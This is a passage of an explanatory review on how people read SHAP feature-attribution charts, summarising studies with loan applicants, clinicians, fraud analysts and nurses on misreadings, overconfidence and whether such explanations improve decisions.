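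Causal Shapley values still explain a model's output, as *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) points out. If the bank's model overstates the danger of debt, the causal bars will overstate it too. To find out whether lower debt prevents default, the bank would have to study borrowers, for example by offering repayment help to a random half of a group and comparing how many in each half later default.

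## How do non-specialists read these explanations?

A loan officer who reads the applicant's bars correctly learns that missed payments, high debt and the new account all raised her score above the typical approved applicant's 10%, and that missed payments contributed most. The officer also realises that the bars don't show what would happen if the applicant repaid her debt, or whether 40% is a good estimate of her risk.

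Most people in studies can read what the bars show, but far fewer recognise what the bars leave undetermined, and those who miss this often feel confident. How a study measures understanding therefore matters. Felt understanding is people's own rating of how well they understand, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions with right answers, such as what the model will predict for a new case.

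### Reading the bars and reading beyond them

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. Each saw a SHAP chart for "Alex", who had asked for a higher credit limit and received a score of 31. A higher score meant a better chance of approval.

| Question about Alex | Does the chart answer it? | What participants did |
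|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact? | Yes | All nine used the size of the contributions |
| Did this feature help or hurt the score? | Yes | All nine used the sign |
| If this feature increased, would the score rise or fall? | No | Four worked out an answer from the bar anyway |
| What could Alex change to reach a score of 50? | No | Three worked out an answer from the bars anyway |

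One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This would be bad advice if one of the features were debt. Even someone who knows that debt is harmful can't tell from the bar what a small repayment would do, as the earlier example of models A and B shows.

Participants made the opposite mistake with a counterfactual explanation, which listed the smallest changes that would give Alex a better score. Seven of the nine assumed that the listed features had mattered most to the original score. A loan officer who reasoned the same way would think debt was the main reason for the applicant's 40%, because low debt would have led to approval.

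Seeing several explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes. The researchers showed participants the SHAP chart, the counterfactual and a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change as each feature varied. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. One had wrongly judged the features' importance from the curves, saw a similar result in the SHAP chart, and took this as proof that the curves were a good way to judge importance. The same participant later saw a chart of overall importance weights and found its different ranking "very confusing". The two charts show different kinds of importance, but nothing on the screen explained this.

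Nine interviews can show that a mistake occurs but not how common it is, so Xuan and colleagues also tested 316 people online, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. In one group, 54 people saw only SHAP charts, with a short note on what such a chart communicates, and answered ten questions about two new applicants. The charts contained the answers to four questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The average score was 49.3%, so this group can't have done well on both kinds of question. Someone who got only the four answerable questions right would score 40%. Participants who had first questioned a chatbot designed to point out a chart's limits did much better.

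The marking was strict. A participant who says from experience that paying on time helps a credit score gets no mark because the chart doesn't show it, though the answer would usually be right in ordinary life. The test is fairer as a measure of whether people can separate what they learned from the chart from what they already believed. That distinction matters to an officer who has to justify a decision by the model's output.

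### Why an easy chart can mislead

In an earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in Britain, about four in five of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. One was a bar chart of importance weights for the whole model, with no SHAP values for individual patients. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to decide whether one statement was true or false, but not the other.

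The importance chart was among the easier explanations to read. When participants judged a statement that could be checked against the chart, such as whether glucose was the most important factor, 68% were right, compared with 53% for a counterfactual explanation and 50% for a display of the model's own formula or decision tree.

The open statement for the importance chart was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. An importance weight doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer". The paper's regression results imply that only about 20% chose it, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing. For the counterfactual explanation, 39% correctly answered "cannot infer" to the open statement.

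The choice of example is probably part of the problem. Most people have heard that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes, so the statement sounds true whatever the chart shows. But loan officers also have beliefs about which features make a loan risky, and familiar labels on a chart make it easy for them to assume the direction of each feature's effect.

Participants who misread the importance chart were also more confident in their answers than those who saw its limits. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it for fewer than two on average. More educated participants did somewhat better on both kinds of statement. Graph literacy didn't help, and participants who scored higher on a test of it did slightly worse on the statements that could be judged from the explanations.

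### From sixteen loans to the whole model

An officer who sees dozens of charts a week will start to form an idea of how the model works in general. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examined how well people do this. Participants played private lenders and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red cells marked values that raised the risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed its SHAP value. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also look up other loans and enter invented borrowers.

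Forty people from a university mailing list took part in the study with a moderator guiding them by video call, and 107 online workers, all with degrees, took part alone. Participants explored the spreadsheet, wrote a short account of how the model worked, took a test and then saw their results. They rated their own understanding after each stage.

| Stage just completed | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
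|---|---|---|
| Saw the predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Explored the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Took the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Participants placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands in six of them, and picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers in the other two. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66. Guessing would average about 1.86.

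The online group felt that the SHAP values had improved their understanding, and neither writing an account of the model nor taking the test changed their minds much. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding only when they saw their marks, and their final ratings were lower than the ones they gave before seeing any explanation. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to demonstrate it. The moderated group spent more than twice as long exploring the values, and many of them noticed gaps in their understanding as soon as they tried to write an explanation.

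Participants may still have learned something, since their answers were on average a little over one band away from the right one, compared with 1.7 for guessing. The test was hard because the model had seven features that interacted. Everyone had seen SHAP values before the test, so the study can't show how much the values helped. Some of the final drop may reflect disappointment at a low mark. The study does show that a high rating for "I understand this model" is poor evidence that someone can predict what the model will do.

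Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. They looked for rules that always held, checked them against other loans and looked more closely when they found exceptions. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found a borrower who broke the rule. Others remembered, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but overlooked another feature that had contributed. Some assumed that if having two dependents had a certain effect, having more would strengthen it. When they found a case that didn't fit, they called the model illogical.

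A loan officer can misread the applicant's chart in the same ways. An officer who sees "high debt: +10" may wrongly expect the next applicant with the same debt to get +10. If that person has never missed a payment and has an old account, debt adds only 4 points, because its effect depends on missed payments.

Better explanations may not be enough to help non-specialists understand a system. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people artificial data, which they could have no prior beliefs about, and explanations resembling feature attributions. The researchers constructed the explanations themselves, so they knew how accurate each one was. Participants then predicted what a simulated AI would decide. Even among those who saw fully correct explanations, only some did much better than chance. Less accurate explanations reduced the number of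 people who understood the system, but didn't lower everyone's performance equally.

### Close to the threshold

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, found that SHAP charts were harder to understand for cases near a model's dividing line. An officer most needs to understand the score in these cases. Their model sorted homes in Boston into low, medium and high prices. Of the 46 participants, 22 saw SHAP charts and 24 saw charts from LIME, another method that gives each feature a weight for one prediction.

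Participants studied explanations for three homes that the model had classed as low-priced, then answered four questions about how the features affected the model's prediction for each of two new homes. They gained points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones. The SHAP group averaged 8.18 for the home that the model had confidently classed as low-priced and 5.55 for the home near the dividing line. The LIME group averaged 5.42 and 6.0 for the same two homes, a difference small enough to be chance.

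When the researchers asked 20 participants which home had been more difficult, 15 chose the clear-cut one, far from the dividing line. None of these 15 had answered the questions about the other home correctly. They had seen the clear-cut home first and felt they were getting used to the charts. The SHAP group's scores fell on the second home, when practice should have helped, which makes the result more convincing. However, the study used only one home of each kind, so something else about the second home may have made it difficult.

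SHAP software stretches a chart's bars to fill the available space, so a feature can have a long bar even when every contribution is small. Eight SHAP users complained that the charts were confusing and that changes in scale had fooled them. In the loan example, the second applicant has a score of 13% and bars of +1.6, +1.0 and +0.4, but the chart would look just like the first applicant's except for the numbers on the axis. A bank can prevent this by using the same scale for every applicant.

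All of the participants had experience in machine learning or data science, though most were new to explanation methods. Those with more SHAP experience scored higher, so loan officers would presumably find the charts at least as difficult. But experienced users can also struggle. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used such tools at work. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary, even these specialists took the charts at face value and failed to use them to find problems with the data or the model. Chromik and colleagues also cite a case study of fraud detection whose users didn't question the explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.

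In a trial run, Jalali and colleagues noticed that people were interpreting the names of the features, such as "crime rate", instead of the chart, so they replaced the names with codes from F1 to F5. This kept the names from influencing the test, but a chart used in a bank would show the real names. At work, people read each bar together with what they already believe about the feature.

### "That matches what I would have guessed"

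Prior belief matters a great deal to clinicians. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned system that warns when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. They showed each person three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a short rule based on two laboratory values.

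Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first. They liked the colours and bars, and said they could take in the main points quickly. But seven made comments that showed they were confused about what the values meant, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced the chart. Several found the axis labels and units unclear. One cardiologist said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." The clinicians said a short explanation cleared up the confusion.

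Ten participants said that the bars agreed with their clinical judgement. The most important feature was a blood marker of strain on the heart, which one cardiologist would have guessed "at first glance". Such agreement is a weak reason to trust a prediction, because a model can give the right marker far too much weight or produce a convincing chart from a mixed-up blood sample. Agreement was also likely because two senior cardiologists had checked before the interviews that the case and the explanations were plausible, so no participant saw a chart that looked wrong.

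Participants didn't always favour familiar explanations. Ten criticised the two-value rule as too simple, and one dismissed it with "I already knew that". They seem to have wanted an explanation that confirmed their view and added some detail.

The cardiologists were more cautious about the counterfactual table, which showed that a higher level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, would lower the predicted risk. One warned that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. A SHAP bar for haemoglobin can suggest the same treatment, though less directly. Another cardiologist said of the SHAP chart, "I'd factor this into medication dosing". That may be sensible for a doctor who uses the bar as a reminder to investigate anaemia, but risky for one who takes it as evidence that changing the value will help the patient.

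Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care in Australia about what happens when explanations conflict. The clinicians saw records of two patients whom an alert system had correctly identified as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, each of two explanation methods listed the three main factors behind the alert. In one case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, but the other method didn't list that sign. In the other case, both methods listed the sign but ranked it differently.

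The conflict didn't trouble the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. A senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Most said that an alert would lead them to review the patient and consider other information. Six said that an accurate prediction mattered more to their trust than an accurate explanation. But when an explanation mattered, they preferred the familiar one. Twelve of the 14 said in some form that they trusted a tool because it agreed with their own thinking. One doctor chose a method because "it fits with my ground truth".

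This tolerance makes sense in intensive care, where an alert sends someone to examine the patient and the examination shows whether the alert was right. But it depends on the alert being right, which the clinician on duty doesn't know yet. It also wouldn't work for a loan officer who has to tell an applicant why the bank refused her. If two methods give different lists of reasons, the officer can't dismiss the difference by saying that the refusal was correct. Choosing the list that best fits the officer's own view would hide the cases in which the model used something unexpected.

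Neither study tested whether the clinicians had read the explanations correctly. Even less is known about patients. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that most research on how these methods help people understand a prediction has been about clinicians. It also cites work in which lay people tended to underestimate their risk, so a patient can misjudge the score before looking at the bars.

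### When a study counts views

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan that introduced scheduling software with SHAP explanations. Every nurse had an hour of training, which included how to interpret SHAP values, and 82 then looked at the explanations regularly. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, 111 said they increased trust, and 100 said they helped identify ways to improve their priority in scheduling.

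These figures all measure use or self-reported understanding. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether nurses interpreted the rankings correctly. They also found that nurses who viewed the explanations more often were more satisfied, but note that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to view them.

Testing how nurses read these explanations would be especially useful here, because SHAP explained a score rather than the scheduling decision. The score came from a model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on. A separate program then drew up the schedule, taking into account staffing levels, rest periods, skills and everyone's preferences. A nurse whose SHAP chart shows a low fatigue score may conclude that this is why she has to work on Saturday night, when the real reason could be that nobody else with her qualifications was free.

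Managers reported fewer complaints, and one said they showed the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned a shift. But the schedules had also become fairer. New nurses made up 27% of the staff, and their share of night shifts fell from 42% to 27% after the change. The nurses may have had less to complain about, whether or not they understood the charts.

### Five misreadings

The mistakes participants made in these studies, and some that critics have warned about, fall into five groups. Researchers have measured some of these mistakes much better than others.

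| Misreading | What a loan officer might think | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "If she repays the debt, her score will fall by 10 points." | Partly measured. Xuan and colleagues tested beliefs about what would change the score. Confusion about what makes people default is mostly argued. |
| Completeness | "The chart tells me all I need to know about this score." | Partly measured. Xuan and colleagues found that few people noticed what an importance chart left open. |
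| Generalising from one case | "High debt always adds 10 points." | Measured. Chromik and colleagues found that people predicted other cases poorly and overrated their understanding. |
| Agreement taken as proof | "Missed payments come first, as I expected, so the 40% must be right." | Reported in interviews by Haas and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues, but not measured. |
| Size taken as certainty | "The bar is long, so the model must be sure." | Argued. Jalali and colleagues found that users misjudged bar lengths, but didn't ask about certainty. |

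These studies didn't test the simpler question of whether people treat a partial list of features as complete. When a screen shows four of a model's 50 features, a reader may assume that the other 46 didn't matter. A researcher could check this by asking people how much of the gap between the prediction and the model's average prediction comes from the features shown.

Limited evidence suggests that people look to the bars of a SHAP chart for signs of how certain the prediction is. When Haas and colleagues asked 15 clinicians what the chart revealed about the prediction's reliability or accuracy, nine gave a favourable answer, although the chart contains no such information. The question was worded as if it did, so a neutral test might give a lower figure.

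None of these tests involved working loan officers, and a bank would learn more from testing its own. It could show them the applicant's chart and ask what her score would be if the missed payments were a clerical error, offering "18%", "24%" and "cannot tell from this chart" as answers. The last answer is correct, and an officer who chooses 24% has wrongly subtracted the bar from the score.

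## Do these explanations lead to better decisions?

Researchers have to look at loan officers' decisions to find out whether the bars are useful, because an officer can misread an applicant's bars and still make the right decision, or read them correctly and approve a loan that goes bad.

They also need to compare officers who see the score and the bars with officers who see only the score, because the bank already has the score and needs to know whether adding the bars improves decisions. Suppose officers decide 70% of applications correctly without help, 78% with the score, and 78% with the score and the bars. Comparing the last group with unaided officers would show an 8-point gain, even though the bars added nothing to what officers achieved with the score alone.

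Some well-known studies do not compare decisions made with an explanation to decisions made with the prediction alone. Lundberg and colleagues found that five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen better with a display of predictions and explanations than without it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of the anaesthetists saw the prediction without the explanation, so the explanation may have added nothing.

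Reviews that pool many experiments suggest that, on average, explanations add little to the predictions they accompany. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with explained predictions than on their own, but no better than with the predictions alone. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, also found that explained predictions improved performance, but that the explanations contributed little to it. The explanations' apparent effect depended on each study's risk of bias. These averages can hide differences between explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes a literature in which some explanations improve decisions and others have little effect or do harm.

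### Accuracy, agreement, time and confidence

Imagine that a model makes recommendations on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them.

| | Score alone | Score and bars |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officers follow | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers overrule | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 76 | 76 |
| Decisions that agree with the model | 72 | 88 |

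The officers are right equally often with and without the bars, but they accept 16 wrong recommendations when they see the bars and 8 when they don't. Researchers would miss this over-reliance if they measured only accuracy, and might report it as a gain in trust if they measured only agreement.

Time and confidence also need separate measurements. Faster decisions at the same accuracy save the bank money, but greater confidence alone doesn't, and it may lead an officer to stop looking for errors in the file.

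### Students checking alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) made the right comparison by showing all participants a case's features and the model's score, and adding a SHAP chart only in some conditions. The 159 participants, mostly students, judged whether the model was right to flag each case, much as a fraud analyst does with an alert.

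In the larger experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, first without the chart and then with it. They were right 59% of the time without it and 61% with it, and a statistical test indicated that any true difference was smaller than 5 percentage points. The chart didn't change how much mental effort they reported either.

Participants who see the same case twice may stick to their first answer. In the other experiment, 57 people judged predictions about pupils' mathematics results and saw each case only once. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference, but this test was much less precise. Its results were compatible with the chart either halving the odds of a right answer or more than doubling them.

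The chart did affect what participants thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. SHAP drew attention to information that people would otherwise have overlooked, but this didn't measurably improve their answers. In written reflections after the larger experiment, students cited the features most often, followed by the model's score.

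### Three fraud analysts, two experiments

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then also with a model's score, and finally also with the six features that contributed most to that score.

With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about the same as chance. When SHAP explanations were added, accuracy rose to almost 60%. In the original tests, none of the three explanation methods differed significantly in accuracy from the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain from explanations as statistically significant.

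Amarasinghe and colleagues then ran a new experiment with the same analysts and the same retailer, using transactions the analysts had not seen before. They made several changes to bring it closer to the analysts' real work and to test the explanations more strictly:

- About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the actual rate among those that analysts review.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or decline it.
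- The main measure was money lost, not the number of wrong decisions.
- Two sham explanations showed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.
- Analysts rated their confidence in every condition.

Money lost is the revenue the retailer loses through wrong decisions, including the customer's future purchases, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Under the researchers' assumptions, refusing a legitimate $100 order costs $80 on average, because the customer may pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. A display that prevented ten such refusals but led to three more such approvals would result in seven more right decisions and lose the retailer $100.

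| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 | Money lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

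This time the score saved 28 seconds per transaction and raised accuracy by about 6 points. It barely changed the money lost, because the analysts turned away fewer legitimate customers but caught no more of the fraud. Adding SHAP did not improve accuracy or reduce losses, and it slowed analysts by 16 seconds per transaction, or about 53 minutes a day for an analyst with 200 cases. Analysts decided about as well with the sham explanations as with SHAP.

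The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They said "I'm sure" over 10 percentage points more often with the real explanations than with the score alone. The sham explanations didn't have this effect, so the analysts could tell something was wrong with them.

The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, which complicates the comparison. SHAP was the first explanation they saw, so they may have spent some of the extra time getting used to it. The sham explanations came last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

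### Why the conclusion changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusion to their more realistic design. They changed too much at once for anyone to isolate the effect of each change, but the published figures offer some clues.

The score improved accuracy but made little difference to the amount of money lost, so whether it helped depends on the measure. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide when fraud is rare. With fraud in 15% of cases, an analyst who approved everything would catch none of it but still be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

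SHAP's apparent advantage probably disappeared more because of chance than because of the realistic fraud rate. The poor result for the score alone came from only 200 transactions and didn't recur with 500. The fraud rate doesn't explain the change, because the 2021 analysts would still have been more accurate with SHAP if only 15% of transactions had been fraudulent. With the same error rates on each kind of transaction, their accuracy would have been about 79% with SHAP and 72% with the score alone.

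Future studies could use sham explanations, which show random features, to check whether any improvement comes from the SHAP values. If SHAP explanations had improved decisions in this study, an equal improvement from the sham ones would have shown that the SHAP values were not responsible.

### Eight versions of SHAP

Both experiments used only one version of SHAP and the same three analysts. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues widened the test in April 2026 to eight versions and 37 participants, who completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, but many of the others knew machine learning and SHAP well.

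The cases came from five datasets: card payments from a real fraud-detection system, two sets of credit records, census data on income, and health data from pregnant women. Two types of model scored the cases. Participants saw the versions in random order, along with control cases that had a score but no explanation, all in the same screen layout. For each case, they decided "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

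The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of decisions made with strong confidence. Accuracy and confidence are compared with no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation.

| SHAP version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
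| Fixed reference at the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, drawing each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual, using altered cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Counterfactual, using real cases | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy or shortened the typical review, but the accuracy estimates are rough. For someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, the most favourable estimate, 1.19, is compatible with accuracy anywhere from about 77% to 87% with one, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. Marginal sampling, which suits officers who want to know what the model used, had the lowest estimate, but this could also be due to chance.

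Confidence rose most with the average reference, the conditional version and the counterfactual version that uses altered cases, but accuracy with all three was almost the same as without an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The rise in confidence doesn't prove that participants followed more wrong scores, though, and it could be harmless if they had been too unsure of themselves before.

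The accuracy of the model's score mattered much more than the choice of explanation. The further the score was from the truth, the more likely participants were to get the case wrong.

The study also tested the technical quality scores that developers often use to compare explanation methods without human participants. One score measures how quickly the model's confidence drops when the most important features are removed first. Others measure whether the credit goes to only a few features, or how much a small change in the input alters the explanation. Good scores didn't predict that participants would find an explanation clear or feel confident in their decisions. The counterfactual version that uses real cases concentrated the credit on the fewest features, yet participants rated it as one of the most confusing.

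Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-prevention company whose staff also helped write both earlier fraud studies. The findings would do little to help sell explanations as a product, but the three studies are not independent of one another. The researchers add that a controlled experiment can't show how people adapt over months of use, and that results may differ for images or text.

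### A popular chart and wrong predictions

None of the fraud studies reported how often explanations led people to accept a wrong score. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right. A small hospital study raises the same concern about SHAP.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to each review the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients. Each case came with a prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could recover at home, and with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree, and a diagram from another type of model.

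The SHAP chart was the favourite. Infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72% of their cases and emergency doctors in 44%. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree.

The clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

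That suggests serious over-reliance, but the study can't show that SHAP caused it. No one saw a prediction without explanations, and the clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three. The right predictions always came first, which may have built up trust. A prediction also counted as "wrong" simply because it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and either choice may have been reasonable for a borderline patient. Still, the fact that the clinicians liked the chart isn't evidence that it helped them notice bad predictions.

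### What could an explanation add?

A meta-analysis of 370 results, cited in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), found that explanations didn't significantly improve decisions. The paper's own theory helps to explain why. Software calculates an explanation from the features and the model's output. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision maker, who already has both and knows exactly how they relate to the outcome, learns nothing new from the explanation.

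Officers don't always use all the information they have, and a chart's bars can help them do so. A bar might draw attention to a new account that the officer had overlooked, or to missed payments that the officer knows are a clerical error. But even a perfect chart can't improve the decisions of officers who already take everything relevant into account.

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that separate these possibilities. Suppose a bank would be right 70% of the time if it approved everyone, and an ideal reader of the files would be right 85%. The bank's officers are right 80% of the time when they see only the score and 82% when they also see the bars.

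| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | How much an ideal reader gains from the files, compared with the best single rule for everyone | 85 − 70 = 15 points |
| Human-complementary value | How much of the useful information is missing from the officers' own decisions | 85 − 80 = 5 points |
| Behavioural value | How much the explanation improves the officers' decisions in a trial | 82 − 80 = 2 points |

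The bank can estimate the first two before it tests any explanation. Here the officers could gain 5 percentage points of accuracy, and they gain 2 of them with the bars. If they were already right 84% of the time, they could gain only 1 point, and a trial of a new chart would probably not be worth the cost.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and on their own they used little of the available information. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may have come from something other than the explanation's content, perhaps closer reading. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. They already used nearly all the information the explanations could provide, and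 the explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a hospital

Some explanations have clearly improved decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with Siemens factory workers who looked for faulty electronic products and with 113 American radiologists who looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score. A randomly chosen half or so also saw a heatmap, a type of feature attribution that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score.

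| | Workers, score alone | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score alone | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy in both groups without significantly slowing anyone down. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, accuracy on faulty items and accuracy on sound ones, so nobody can score well by calling everything sound.

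The factory workers improved in every respect. With heatmaps, 73% of them did better than the model alone, which is an unusually high share. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), only 30% of participants who saw just an AI's predictions beat the AI, and neutral written explanations made little difference.

With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the model's right predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones. Their decisions still improved overall because they had previously rejected many right predictions. With a less accurate model, the same change in behaviour could have made their decisions worse.

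The heatmaps probably worked so well in the factory because workers could check them at a glance. When a heatmap marked a spot on a circuit board, the worker could compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. With the applicant's bars, an officer can check whether she missed the payments, but can't tell from the file whether she will default.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues consider this too narrow. A general notice that a model is often wrong doesn't let people verify any single recommendation, but it can prompt them to make better use of their own knowledge.

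### Highlighting what people miss

SHAP values have also improved decisions, but only when supplemented. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 Americans to estimate house prices, first on their own and then with a model's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house. The researchers relabelled two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their values so that people could make little use of them.

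One model used all six features, so it had information the participants lacked. Some participants saw only its prediction, others also saw SHAP values in dollars, and a third group saw the SHAP values with certain features highlighted. The researchers chose the highlights by collecting price estimates from other people beforehand and calculating where the model's information would add most to human judgement.

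Participants' average error fell by 5.96 percentage points from their first estimates when they saw the prediction alone. It fell by practically the same amount, 5.88 points, with ordinary SHAP values, and by 6.94 points with the highlights. For a $200,000 house, the highlights reduced the error by about $2,000 more.

The highlights didn't help with another model, which was equally accurate but used only the four features people could understand. With highlights, error fell by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 for that model across all three displays. Highlighting seems to help when the model's predictions reflect something people don't know, and it may distract them otherwise.

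The researchers deliberately gave one model an information advantage, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often it would in practice. A bank could try something similar by recording officers' decisions before they see the score and comparing those decisions with what borrowers later did. If officers regularly underestimated the risk from new accounts, the chart could highlight the applicant's +4 even though it is her shortest bar.

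## Does putting the values into words or adding context help?

Instead of three bars, the bank could give the loan officer a sentence for each feature. The one for missed payments might read: "Missed payments account for 16 of the 30 percentage points by which this applicant's estimated risk of default (40%) exceeds a typical approved applicant's (10%), but the estimate wouldn't necessarily fall by 16 points without them." This sentence takes much longer to read than a bar, but it includes the reference, the unit and the limit of the claim, which most charts leave out.

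Researchers have tried four main ways to make SHAP values easier to use.

| Redesign | What the loan officer might see |
|---|---|
| Text | The sentence about missed payments |
| Context | A note that most approved applicants have no missed payments, and why lenders look at them |
| Exploration | A control for changing the debt figure, which shows that low debt would bring the score to 24% |
| Generated prose | A paragraph that a language model writes from the SHAP values |

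In most studies, people prefer explanations that put the values into words or add context, and feel they understand them better. Fewer studies test whether people's understanding improves, and there is little evidence so far that they make better decisions.

### Simpler numbers or plainer words?

A redesign can change what an explanation contains or only how it looks. To separate the two, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 changes one feature to the reference's value, leaves the others alone and reports how much the score changes. For the loan applicant, those changes are the drops of 22, 16 and 4 points calculated earlier.

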